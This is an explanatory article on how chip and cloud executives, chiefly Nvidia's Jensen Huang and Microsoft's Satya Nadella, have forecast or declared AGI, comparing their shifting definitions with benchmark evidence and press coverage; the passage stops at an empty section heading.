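# AGI timeline claims by the companies that sell AI chips and cloud computing

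## What chip and cloud suppliers sell, and what they mean by AGI

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I think we've achieved AGI," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, but researchers have no agreed test for it. Huang is the best known of several executives who have said when AGI will come, or that it is here, while running companies that supply the AI industry with chips, memory, servers or rented computing capacity. These executives are well placed to know something about AI progress, because they see large orders early and their engineers work with the laboratories that build the models. But their companies also sell more when customers expect AI to keep improving. A claim is informative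 to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if it were false. To judge that, a listener needs to know how the speaker's company earns money and which of several meanings of AGI the speaker has in mind.

### Who pays whom

The money starts with people and companies, who pay a model developer either a monthly subscription to a chatbot or a fee for each use of a model inside their own software. A model developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is building and selling AI models. Investors add a good deal more, because developers have spent faster than they earn. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly told investors it took in $13 billion in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion in cash.

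Developers rent most of their computers from cloud companies, the largest of which, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Cloud companies buy from server makers such as Dell and Foxconn, which build machines around processors from chip designers, mainly Nvidia. Most chip designers own no factories. They pay a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, and buy fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest foundry. Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing, develops its own models, and designs and sells AI chips.

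Suppose that a model developer raises $10 billion. The amounts here are illustrative, though two of the ratios come from company accounts. The developer spends $2 billion on wages, data and offices and pays $8 billion to a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $2 billion for electricity, staff and profit and spends the other $6 billion on equipment and buildings. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the cloud companies' accounts, Google's managers told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of their spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking gear and 35% to data centres. At that ratio, $3.9 billion goes to a server maker and $2.1 billion to the firms that construct the buildings and install their power and cooling. The server maker keeps $0.9 billion for assembly and minor parts and pays $3 billion to a chip designer.

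Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 75% in the quarter that *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) describes. On $3 billion of sales, a chip designer with that margin passes $0.75 billion to the foundry and the memory makers and keeps $2.25 billion, out of which it pays for research and taxes. Different assumptions about rent or server prices would change these sums, but not the margin. At that margin, a dollar of extra chip orders is worth far more to the designer than a dollar of extra sales is to most manufacturers.

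Developers use the rented chips to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Training can occupy a very large number of chips at once. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang said GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had earlier deleted a post that gave the number as 300,000.

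For inference, developers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, often a word or part of one. The number of tokens used to produce an answer varies widely. The results table for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, lists 5.1 million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 21.5 million for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with almost the same pass rate. Suppliers earn money from both training and inference. In February 2026 Huang told analysts that "compute is revenues", meaning that a cloud company without chips cannot produce tokens and so has nothing to charge for. That fairly describes a cloud company with more customers than capacity, but it doesn't establish that users will keep paying enough for tokens to cover the cost of the chips.

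Unlike in the invented case, the cloud company buys the servers first and recovers the cost from rent over years. Google's managers expect servers and networking equipment to last six years, and data centres seven to forty. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure. Fitzgerald puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the year before, and the four companies' guidance for the whole year totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud arm, for instance, accounts for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

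Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. Over twelve months the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Spending on that scale depends on managers' beliefs about how much computing people will want several years from now, and suppliers' public claims that AGI is close, or here, bear on those beliefs.

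Nvidia earns nearly all of its revenue from data centres, which brought in $197.3 billion of its $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

### Three ways to define AGI

Huang based his March 2024 forecast on a definition of AGI as a system that does well on the tests people set for one another. Anybody can check a score, but exams are short, and their questions come with all the necessary information and have known answers, which a model may have seen during training.

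OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more broadly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must act without a person steering each step and do better than people at more than half of the work the economy pays for. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, whole jobs or wages, and each reading would set a different threshold. OpenAI now puts less weight on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which describes new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

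A definition of AGI based on abilities draws on psychology. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, list ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose to test an AI system on each faculty with private questions that it cannot have seen before, and to give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

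A strong result on one of the ten does not make up for a weak result on another. In the researchers' view, a system that beats 99% of people at reasoning but falls below the median person at learning has a significant weakness and lacks the generality of human intelligence. Kahn reads the proposal as requiring AGI to reach at least the median human score on all ten. Burnell and colleagues are a little more cautious and describe what different profiles would mean without naming a pass mark.

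A system can meet the exam definition of AGI but not the other two. GPT-6 Astra, which Huang called AGI in September 2026, could be an example if it does well on every written exam.

The Remote Labor Index provides some of the evidence from paid work that the work definition requires. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this test from 240 real freelance jobs on the platform Upwork, which took freelancers an average of 29 hours per job. Human evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and count a success only if it is at least as good. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 20.8% of the jobs and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. Neither model succeeded on "most" of the jobs. Human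 evaluation matters because an automated judge that the researchers tried gave an earlier model, GPT-5.5, a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that run for months, and including them would probably lower the scores. It also contains a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, where today's models may do worse than they would on ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra scores higher, at 42.6%, in Snorkel AI's table, which covers 55 sub-industries, but even the best model there reaches only 45.9%. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for success on them to show that AI can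 take over a profession from end to end. On the work definition, a low score is therefore stronger evidence against AGI than a high score would be for it.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In July 2026 the record was 15.8%. Because scores are rising this quickly, anyone who cites a failure on this test should give its date.

Autonomy is a separate requirement, and the evidence on it is more anecdotal. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his music playlists from one service to another. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

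GPT-6 Astra could fail the abilities definition for a different reason, because one weak faculty is enough to disqualify it. Learning is the obvious candidate. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them, whereas people retain the skills they pick up. An exam would not reveal this weakness because it tests what the candidate already knows. In March 2026, Kahn listed learning from experience, long-term memory and social understanding as areas where models are far behind the average person.

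However, the measurements behind that judgement are limited. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are missing for much of the list. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill the largest gaps, in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. A team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio used a comparable list of ten abilities to score a real model, GPT-5, which reached 57% of the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it. The case that GPT-6 Astra falls short is therefore stronger on the work definition than on the abilities definition, for which nobody has published the model's full results.

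Speakers also define AGI in other ways. Fridman asked Huang about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition Kahn considers more specific and narrower than most. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied the definition of AGI to profits.

### Four things a supplier can say

Executives at supplier companies make four kinds of statements about the future of AI, and each kind has to be checked differently. The examples here are invented.

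A date forecast gives a time by which AGI will arrive. For example, the head of a memory maker might say, "AI will match people at any office task by the end of 2031." Listeners can check the forecast when the date arrives if they wrote down the speaker's definition of AGI at the start. If the speaker later switches to an easier definition, the forecast will seem to have come true early.

An arrival claim is a claim that AGI already exists, such as "The model our biggest customer released last week is AGI." People can check it immediately. Those who disagree about an arrival claim often agree on what the model can do but differ over what "AGI" requires, so it is useful to ask which definition the speaker is using.

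Some executives decline to use the term. The chief executive of a cloud company might say, "AGI is a slogan, and I care whether our customers get their invoices processed." Such a dismissal contains no prediction, so it cannot turn out wrong. It isn't necessarily evasive. Some computer scientists also avoid the word because they think nobody can measure AGI, and Altman has called it "a very sloppy term". But the dismissal suits a supplier commercially, because a company that has never promised AGI loses nothing if AGI is late.

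A demand forecast predicts purchases, such as "Companies will spend $2 trillion a year on AI computing by 2031." Company accounts will show whether it was right. Spending could reach that level without AGI, through millions of modest uses of less capable systems. It could also fall short even with AGI, if such systems turned out to be cheap to run.

Speakers often combine claims that AGI has arrived with forecasts of demand. For example, an executive might announce that "AGI has arrived, and orders will double next year." If orders do double, the forecast was correct, but that is very little evidence about whether the model was AGI.

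## Pinning down the claim, using Nvidia's statements from 2023 to 2026

Jensen Huang has made all four kinds of statement. He has forecast a date for AGI, said it has arrived, dismissed the term and predicted demand. On an earnings call in August 2026, he did the last three in a single answer. News reports usually quote only one clause of such an answer, so anyone judging the claim first needs to find the rest.

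### How to record a claim

The same steps work for any executive:

1. Find the recording or the full transcript. If only press reports exist, write that down, and rely on the words inside quotation marks more than on the reporter's summary.
2. Copy the question. An answer to "how soon?" differs from an answer to "is it here yet?"
3. Copy the definition of AGI and note who supplied it. If the speaker gave none, write "none", and do not borrow one from an earlier speech.
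4. Turn the time limit into a calendar date.
5. Copy the words that show how sure the speaker was, such as "guessing" or "possible".
6. Keep reading for several minutes past the quotable sentence and copy any caveats.
7. Compare the headline with these notes.

The claim needs a calendar date because an executive who says "within five years" every spring moves the deadline back a year each time and so can never miss it.

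### Five years, for exams

The earliest of Huang's statements covered here is from the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2023. According to press reports from the time, he described AGI as software that does about as well as an ordinary person on tests of basic intelligence, and he expected it within five years. The reports summarize his remarks, so the recording is needed to confirm his exact words.

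He gave a fuller answer on 1 March 2024, at an economic summit at Stanford University. According to the Reuters report *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024), he was asked how long it would take to create computers that can think like humans. Huang replied that this depended on the definition. If AGI meant passing tests, and the computer science industry were given a list of every test anyone could think of, he said, "I'm guessing in five years time, we'll do well on every single one." At the time, AI could pass bar exams but still struggled with specialised medical tests such as gastroenterology.

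He said AGI might be much further away by other definitions. Scientists disagree about how to describe the workings of the human mind, and engineers need a defined goal. He gave no date for AGI under these definitions.

The half with a date is a forecast that people can partly check, with a deadline of March 2029. Its scope is very wide, since a single exam on which AI does badly would make "every single one" false. But Huang set no pass mark, so "do well" could mean a bare pass or a score near the top. He also hedged the forecast with "guessing", and "we" refers to the whole industry.

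The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), which hosted the event, published its own account, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024). It says Huang predicted that AI will pass every human test "in as little as five years", a phrase Nellis also uses in his opening sentence. The phrase changes the meaning slightly, because it describes the earliest plausible date, while Huang's own words read as a best guess. SIEPR's account also replaces "guessing" with "predicted". The two accounts agree on the part of Huang's answer that had no date. Asked whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind, he said he wasn't sure, and that people first had to know "what the definition of success is".

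Huang's five-year forecasts at the DealBook Summit and at Stanford end in November 2028 and March 2029. The three-month difference hardly matters, but his standard for AGI also seems to have risen. If the press reports of 2023 are right, he first meant ordinary human performance on tests of basic intelligence. By the Stanford talk he was including specialist medical exams that most people would fail. The Stanford forecast is therefore harder to meet, and it still has more than two years to run.

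### A billion dollars, but not forever

Two years after Stanford, Lex Fridman asked Huang a different question on his podcast, about an hour and 55 minutes into the transcript the podcast published. Fridman recalled Huang's point that any timeline for AGI depends on the definition, then offered his own, which he half apologised for as "ridiculous". He defined AGI as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning that it could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang interrupted to ask, "A good one or a one?" Fridman said that the company had to be worth more than a billion dollars, and that the work would include inventing something, finding customers, selling to them, and managing a team of people and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

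Huang said, "I think it's now," and then made the statement about having achieved AGI that was reported in the news. When Fridman asked whether an AI could really run such a company, Huang said only that it was "possible". He explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He pictured an agent making a simple web service that a few billion people pay 50 cents each to use before it goes out of business. He said many companies in the early internet era were like that, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could produce today. He did not know what the product would be, and said he couldn't have predicted the earlier hits either. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent" within two minutes of saying AGI had been achieved.

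In this example, three billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1.5 billion, which exceeds Fridman's figure, but three billion customers would be more than a third of humanity. Fridman had also asked for a company *worth* a billion dollars, and a company about to close is worth much less than its past revenue. Huang kept the billion-dollar figure but dropped the requirements that the AI "grow" and "run" the company and, arguably, that the company be "successful". Fridman's definition had also opened with an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia, and Huang's answer to that part was closer to no.

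Huang was confident that today's agents can build the sort of simple website that once made somebody rich, but his suggestion that one of them might earn a billion dollars was speculation. He hedged it with phrases such as "not out of the question" and "I wouldn't be surprised". About ten minutes earlier in the same interview, he had told Fridman that he is "fairly certain" about most of what he says in public, because his words affect other people. A listener could therefore take "it's now" as something he was fairly certain of. But he had also explained that he likes to reason aloud so that people can disagree with a step and not only with the conclusion, and the billion-dollar app is a step of that kind.

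He then turned to people's fear for their jobs. He said that computer vision had become superhuman by about 2020 and that every radiology platform now uses AI, yet the number of radiologists grew. He argued that reading scans is a task, while the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. He also expected the number of software engineers at Nvidia to grow. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI can already do the whole of most people's jobs.

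Even a full transcript needs checking. The podcast's version has Huang and Fridman talking about "Claude" and "Open-Claude", which would point to Anthropic's model. Lockwood, who posted annotated quotations from the episode on his website, heard "Claw" and "OpenClaw". OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, fits the conversation better. Around the same time, Huang called it "definitely the next ChatGPT" on television, according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. Keegan, in *Jensen Huang: We have achieved AGI now... sort of*, reproduced the "Claude" version word for word, so readers could reasonably have thought that Huang was praising Anthropic.

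Press accounts also disagree about when the episode came out. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) dates the release to 22 March 2026. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* and Keegan both give Monday, which was 23 March. The transcript has no release date. The episode may have come out late on Sunday and been picked up by reporters on Monday, but that is a guess, so the date is best recorded as "22 or 23 March".

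### From "kind of senseless" to "AGI has arrived"

Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026 is much better documented. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the official transcript, lists the date and every participant. It opens with the usual legal warning that results may differ from forecasts and that the company will not update its statements.

Someone on the call asked Huang about AGI and recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build better versions of themselves. "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," Huang replied, then called all such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). He said what mattered to the industry was that AI does useful work, that its tokens are profitable, and that more computing would produce more of them.

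Huang hedged this claim. "We could say" is weaker than "I think", and "for many tasks" removes most of what "general" adds to "artificial general intelligence". On the face of it, he was asserting that AI matches people at many separate tasks, which few researchers would dispute. In the answer as Duprey quotes it, Huang mentioned neither the exam definition from Stanford nor Fridman's billion-dollar company.

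Eleven days later, on 6 September, Huang posted on X that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, that the field had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, and that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated the OpenAI team and ended with "400K GPUs coming online next". The post has fewer than thirty words, and two of its five sentences give numbers of Nvidia chips. It does not define AGI, cite a test result or include a caveat.

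Duprey treats the post as a move from caution to declaration. A more innocent explanation for part of the change is that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, between the call and the post, and a new model is a fair reason to change one's mind. But Huang did not mention anything that Astra could do and earlier models could not, so a reader can't tell whether the model or the occasion persuaded him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had declared the start of an "AGI era" at the launch a few days before the post, and Huang may simply have been joining in a customer's celebration. OpenAI's business mattered a great deal to Nvidia, whose finance chief, Colette Kress, had said on the August call that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing.

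Huang returned to the subject the following week at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a business podcast. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes a translated transcript. A host suggested that the AGI moment had come. Huang agreed, and this time he offered a loose definition. He said he needs a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it is superintelligent within that narrow field, with what he put at a tenth of the accidents that human drivers have. He added protein synthesis and virtual screening (computer searches for promising drug molecules) as fields where AI had already reached that level.

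Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, a Vietnamese report, points out that this differs from the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is a system that outdoes people in nearly every field. It dates the appearance to 14 September, while the Chinese transcript gives the 15th, which may be the day the recording went online. Both reports give Huang's words in translation, so the wording is less certain than that of the earnings call, and an English recording would be better to quote.

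At the same event Huang listed several of other people's AI predictions that he considered refuted, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and that it would write 90% of code within a year. He said somebody should keep a record of such forecasts and hold the forecasters to account. It is easy to hold him to his own Stanford forecast, because he gave a date and a definition, but much harder to hold him to his 2026 claims that AGI has arrived.

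In October 2026 an old video circulated in which Huang says that most AI lacks "physical reasoning abilities that children and even our pets have". His example was a ball that rolls off a kitchen counter. To an AI it may seem to have vanished, he said, while a dog runs round the table to fetch it. The video came from the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington, as NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Next AI Frontier* (2026) makes clear, but a viewer who didn't know it was old could easily have concluded that he had gone back on his September claim.

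The speaker's identity also needs checking. NVIDIA announced that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and that the board reinstated him on 23 November. Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO* reports that Kress ran the company in between and took the next earnings call, so any remarks about AI attributed to "Nvidia's chief executive" on that call are hers.

### Where the headlines went wrong

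Most reporters quoted Huang accurately. The mistakes are in the sentences around the quotations.

The largest discrepancy concerns how much Huang claimed in March. The Tom's Guide article says he meant an AI that could do his job and run a company worth trillions of dollars. But the transcript shows that he said the opposite about Nvidia less than two minutes after the quoted sentence. Benzinga's article is more careful than its "bombshell" headline suggests. It credits the definition to Fridman and explains that, for Huang, a company that earns a billion dollars and then shuts down still counts.

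Several writers misattributed the definition. Roytburg wrote in September that Huang had defined AGI himself on the podcast. Jacobs correctly credits Fridman but a few paragraphs later refers to "Huang's definition". The attribution affects how harshly to judge Huang. He took Fridman's fairly hard definition and openly relaxed it while answering, which is a lesser fault than inventing an easy definition and then announcing that AI has met it.

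Under a headline about Nvidia, readers could take the "we" in "we've achieved AGI" to mean that Nvidia itself has built such a system. Huang never claimed that. His example in March was software that other people had written, and in September he congratulated OpenAI. *Nvidia says AGI is here, OpenAI says slow down* (Robinson, 2026) makes a similar but smaller mistake by presenting a chief executive's post on X as a company's position. It is safer to write that Huang thinks the field has reached AGI.

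Accurate reports can still mislead through what they leave out. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* and Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* would leave readers with nearly opposite ideas of Huang's views. On the August call, he had said both that AGI had been achieved for many tasks and that the milestone was beside the point.

Reports count Huang's declarations differently. Roytburg counted the X post as Huang's third, while TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted it as his second of the year. Roytburg named only one of the two earlier occasions, the March podcast, and called it the most recent, so the other must have come before it. Neither count includes the August call. Adding that call and the All-In Summit to TechSpot's two gives four occasions between March and September 2026 on which Huang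 said AGI was here in some sense.

### What the critics concluded, and what the wording supports

TechSpot wrote of Huang's March and September claims that "he sounds like he's just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the X post by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He had one on both occasions, as anyone in his position would, but only the September wording gives evidence of it. TechSpot's reading fits the September post, which puts the AGI claim between the number of chips that trained the model and the number coming next. It fits the March claim less well, because the host raised the subject, Huang named no Nvidia product in his answer, and he volunteered the remark about zero odds, which someone trying to sell chips could have left out.

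A motive doesn't show that a claim is false, either. Jacobs argued that Huang's own examples undercut him, a criticism that doesn't depend on his motives. She said he had replaced a durable human-level mind with "a momentary commercial threshold", and she is right about the web-service example. She also saw a conflict with his remark on the All-In podcast days earlier that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. She took this to imply that AI still needs a great deal of human guidance. That point is weaker, since a manager might want skilled staff to use even a very capable system heavily. The remark is better evidence of Huang's interest in token sales.

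Keegan's "sort of" is a fair summary of Huang's podcast exchange with Fridman. Lockwood and Jacobs agree about what Huang said, and both saw that he had exploited the wording of the question. Lockwood admired the reply, calling it a "smart answer" to the question as Fridman had put it, while Jacobs thought it left the claim without content.

Other critics tested the claim against a definition they chose themselves. Roytburg cites the common standard of a well-educated adult. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, turned it into ten concrete tasks, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. By that standard, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". The list is debatable, since most well-educated adults could not write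 such a screenplay, but anyone can check whether a model passes, and Huang's post gives no such test.

Fridman's standard also remains unmet. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done so.

In the same month, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, a reporter asked Huang directly why Americans should trust him given his company's incentives, though the topic was safety and not AGI. Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on its customers deploying AI safely. He also put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%", a forecast with a date and a number that is far more confident than his "guessing" about exams in 2024.

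Taken literally, Huang's 2026 statements support the claims that AI now does many separate tasks at least as well as people and that an agent might conceivably produce a short-lived commercial hit. They don't support the claim that AI can do most people's jobs, and he has rejected the idea that it could do his.

They also don't show that his 2024 forecast came true early. If he had meant the same thing by AGI when he said "now" as when he said "five years", AI would have beaten his deadline by almost three years, and he could have cited exam results as proof. He cited none in the answers quoted here. Instead, his definition changed each time. At Stanford, AI had to do well on every test that anyone could devise. In March 2026 it needed one profitable product that might not last, in August it needed to manage many tasks, and at the All-In Summit a single task was enough. By his own dating,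 computer vision would have met that last standard around 2020, well before he told the Stanford audience that even exam-passing AI was about five years away.

To change his forecast, Huang would have to keep the definition he gave at Stanford and say that AI now does well on every test, or that it will before March 2029.

| Date | Audience | Definition of AGI | Claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
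| November 2023 | DealBook Summit | About as good as an ordinary person on tests of basic intelligence (from press reports) | Within five years, so by November 2028 | Exact wording needs checking against the recording |
| 1 March 2024 | Economic summit at Stanford | Doing well on every test people can devise | Five years, so by March 2029 | "I'm guessing"; no pass mark |
| 1 March 2024 | The same | Other definitions, such as thinking like a human | No date; may be much further away | Scientists disagree on how to describe the mind |
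| 22 or 23 March 2026 | Lex Fridman Podcast | An AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion (Fridman's) | "I think it's now" | The company need not last; "zero percent" odds of agents building Nvidia |
| 26 August 2026 | Financial analysts on an earnings call | None, apart from "for many tasks" | "We could say" it is already achieved | Such milestones are "kind of senseless" |
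| 6 September 2026 | The public, on X | None | "AGI has arrived", with GPT-6 Astra | None |
| 14 or 15 September 2026 | All-In Summit | Better than people within one narrow field, such as driving | The AGI moment has come | The car need not do anything but drive; wording known from translation |

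## What cloud and other chip executives have said about AGI

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called AGI milestones "nonsensical" eighteen months before Huang told analysts they were "kind of senseless". Microsoft, like Nvidia, is a supplier, renting out computing through its cloud service, Azure. But Nadella has disputed the definition of AGI and given no date for it, whereas Huang has forecast a date and announced that AGI has arrived.

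Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has gone further than Huang by giving a date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, talk mainly about what customers will do with AI and how much computing they will need.

### Nadella's growth test

In a February 2025 interview, whose transcript is titled *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in about four years. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was growth in the whole economy. He complained of "AGI hype" and said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." His preferred benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year.

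His figures were loose. He put growth in rich countries at about 2%, or zero after inflation, and said a new Industrial Revolution should bring 10% or 7%, or 5% in the developed world after inflation. The usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so his starting point was too low, though he added that he is not an economist. The choice among these numbers matters because an economy growing 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, while one growing 10% a year doubles in a little over seven.

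National statistics offices measure growth, and an AI company can't prepare a model for that test the way it can for an exam. The drawback is that growth can lag behind the technology. Nadella returned to Patel's podcast in November 2025, in the episode *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, and said that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years, once the new technology had spread and people had reorganised their work around it. He thought the same process might now take 20 or 25 years. On those numbers, an AI that matched people at everything today might not pass his test until 2045 or later.

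Near the end of the February interview, Patel asked Nadella whether he thinks AGI "is a thing", meaning a system that automates everything anybody can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition because the work people do with their minds keeps changing. He said an agent might take over sorting his email, but he would then have a new job, reviewing the three drafts that mattered. Patel asked whether AI would ever do that job too. Nadella said it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing".

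By that reasoning nobody could ever announce AGI, because each advance would create work that AI had not yet learned. It is hard to prove either man wrong, because Huang's standard fell over time and Nadella's rises whenever AI improves.

Patel objected that horses are still useful on some terrain, yet nobody employs millions of them any more, and the same could happen to people. Nadella answered that societies have prized this narrow kind of mental work for only about 200 years, and that people could keep their "cognitive agency" alongside powerful machines. His answer is about what people will do with their lives, and it leaves open whether machines will also learn the new tasks as they appear, which Patel's definition depends on. AGI could still arrive even if Nadella is right that people will always find work.

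Nadella was much less guarded about computing in the same interview. He called AI workloads "manna from heaven" for cloud companies, saying that agents that start other programs will use far more computing than people typing questions. Patel then asked why, if Nadella thought 10% growth was possible, Microsoft was spending $80 billion a year and not $800 billion. Nadella accepted the logic but said supply has to keep some relation to demand, and that he used Microsoft's inference revenue as a check on how much to build.

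In November 2025 Patel asked Nadella what a cloud company should do if it expects in 2040 the kind of AI that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects in three years. Nadella said Microsoft should treat computing for research as a research expense, scale it up perhaps tenfold every 16 months to two years, and base the rest on demand. He neither accepted nor rejected the 2040 date, which was Patel's, so his entry for a time limit should read "none".

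His co-interviewer Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raised Microsoft's decision to walk away from some data centre sites. SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about nine and a half. A company that expected AGI within three years would probably have kept the sites, but Nadella said he did not want to depend on one large customer or fill his buildings with a single generation of chips.

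### Has Nadella changed his mind?

In 2026 Nadella's language came closer to that of the AI laboratories. In a blog post about the year ahead, he wrote that the industry had moved from discovering what AI can do to spreading it widely, but that it was still at the start of a marathon and much remained unpredictable. He also rejected the idea of AI as a substitute for human work, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful Microsoft susține că inteligența artificială a intrat într-o nouă fază*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Register.

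In June Nadella published an essay that divides what a company owns into "human capital", such as expertise and judgement, and "token capital", the AI systems and agents it builds. He insisted that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows. Shrivastava, in *Satya Nadella says AI needs human direction to avoid running in circles*, noted that the essay contains little doom and no forecast of mass unemployment or of companies that run themselves. That month he also criticised AI companies that announce the end of white-collar jobs, warn that their product could be a weapon and then ask for all the electricity, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, which carried an interview from The Wall Street Journal.

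Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 12 September for AI companies to slow down. The next day, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella posted that superintelligence is worth pursuing only if it helps humanity and stays under human control, and he welcomed "deliberate pacing" (Raj, 2026). Neither *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) nor *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) quotes a definition of superintelligence or a date for it.

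In November 2026, speaking to reporters after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change nearly everything. He again gave no date, and he qualified the label, saying he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" people must ask how to organise politics and business around AGI. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, reports that he warned a single dominant model could become a healthcare company or a bank, or even take over the government.

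He had discussed almost the same scenario a year earlier. In November 2025 he told Patel that if one model were deployed everywhere, saw all the data and kept learning, it would be "game set match". He said the market was moving the other way, with several models in use for coding alone. By November 2026 he was asking what role a firm would have if "all of human capital collapses into token capital". He had come to take the scenario more seriously, or at least to talk about it more, but he still opposed one model winning everything. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models. The Verge's reporter raised the subject after a question about Anthropic's new products for office work, which compete with Microsoft's own.

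### Agents, jobs and an undersea cable

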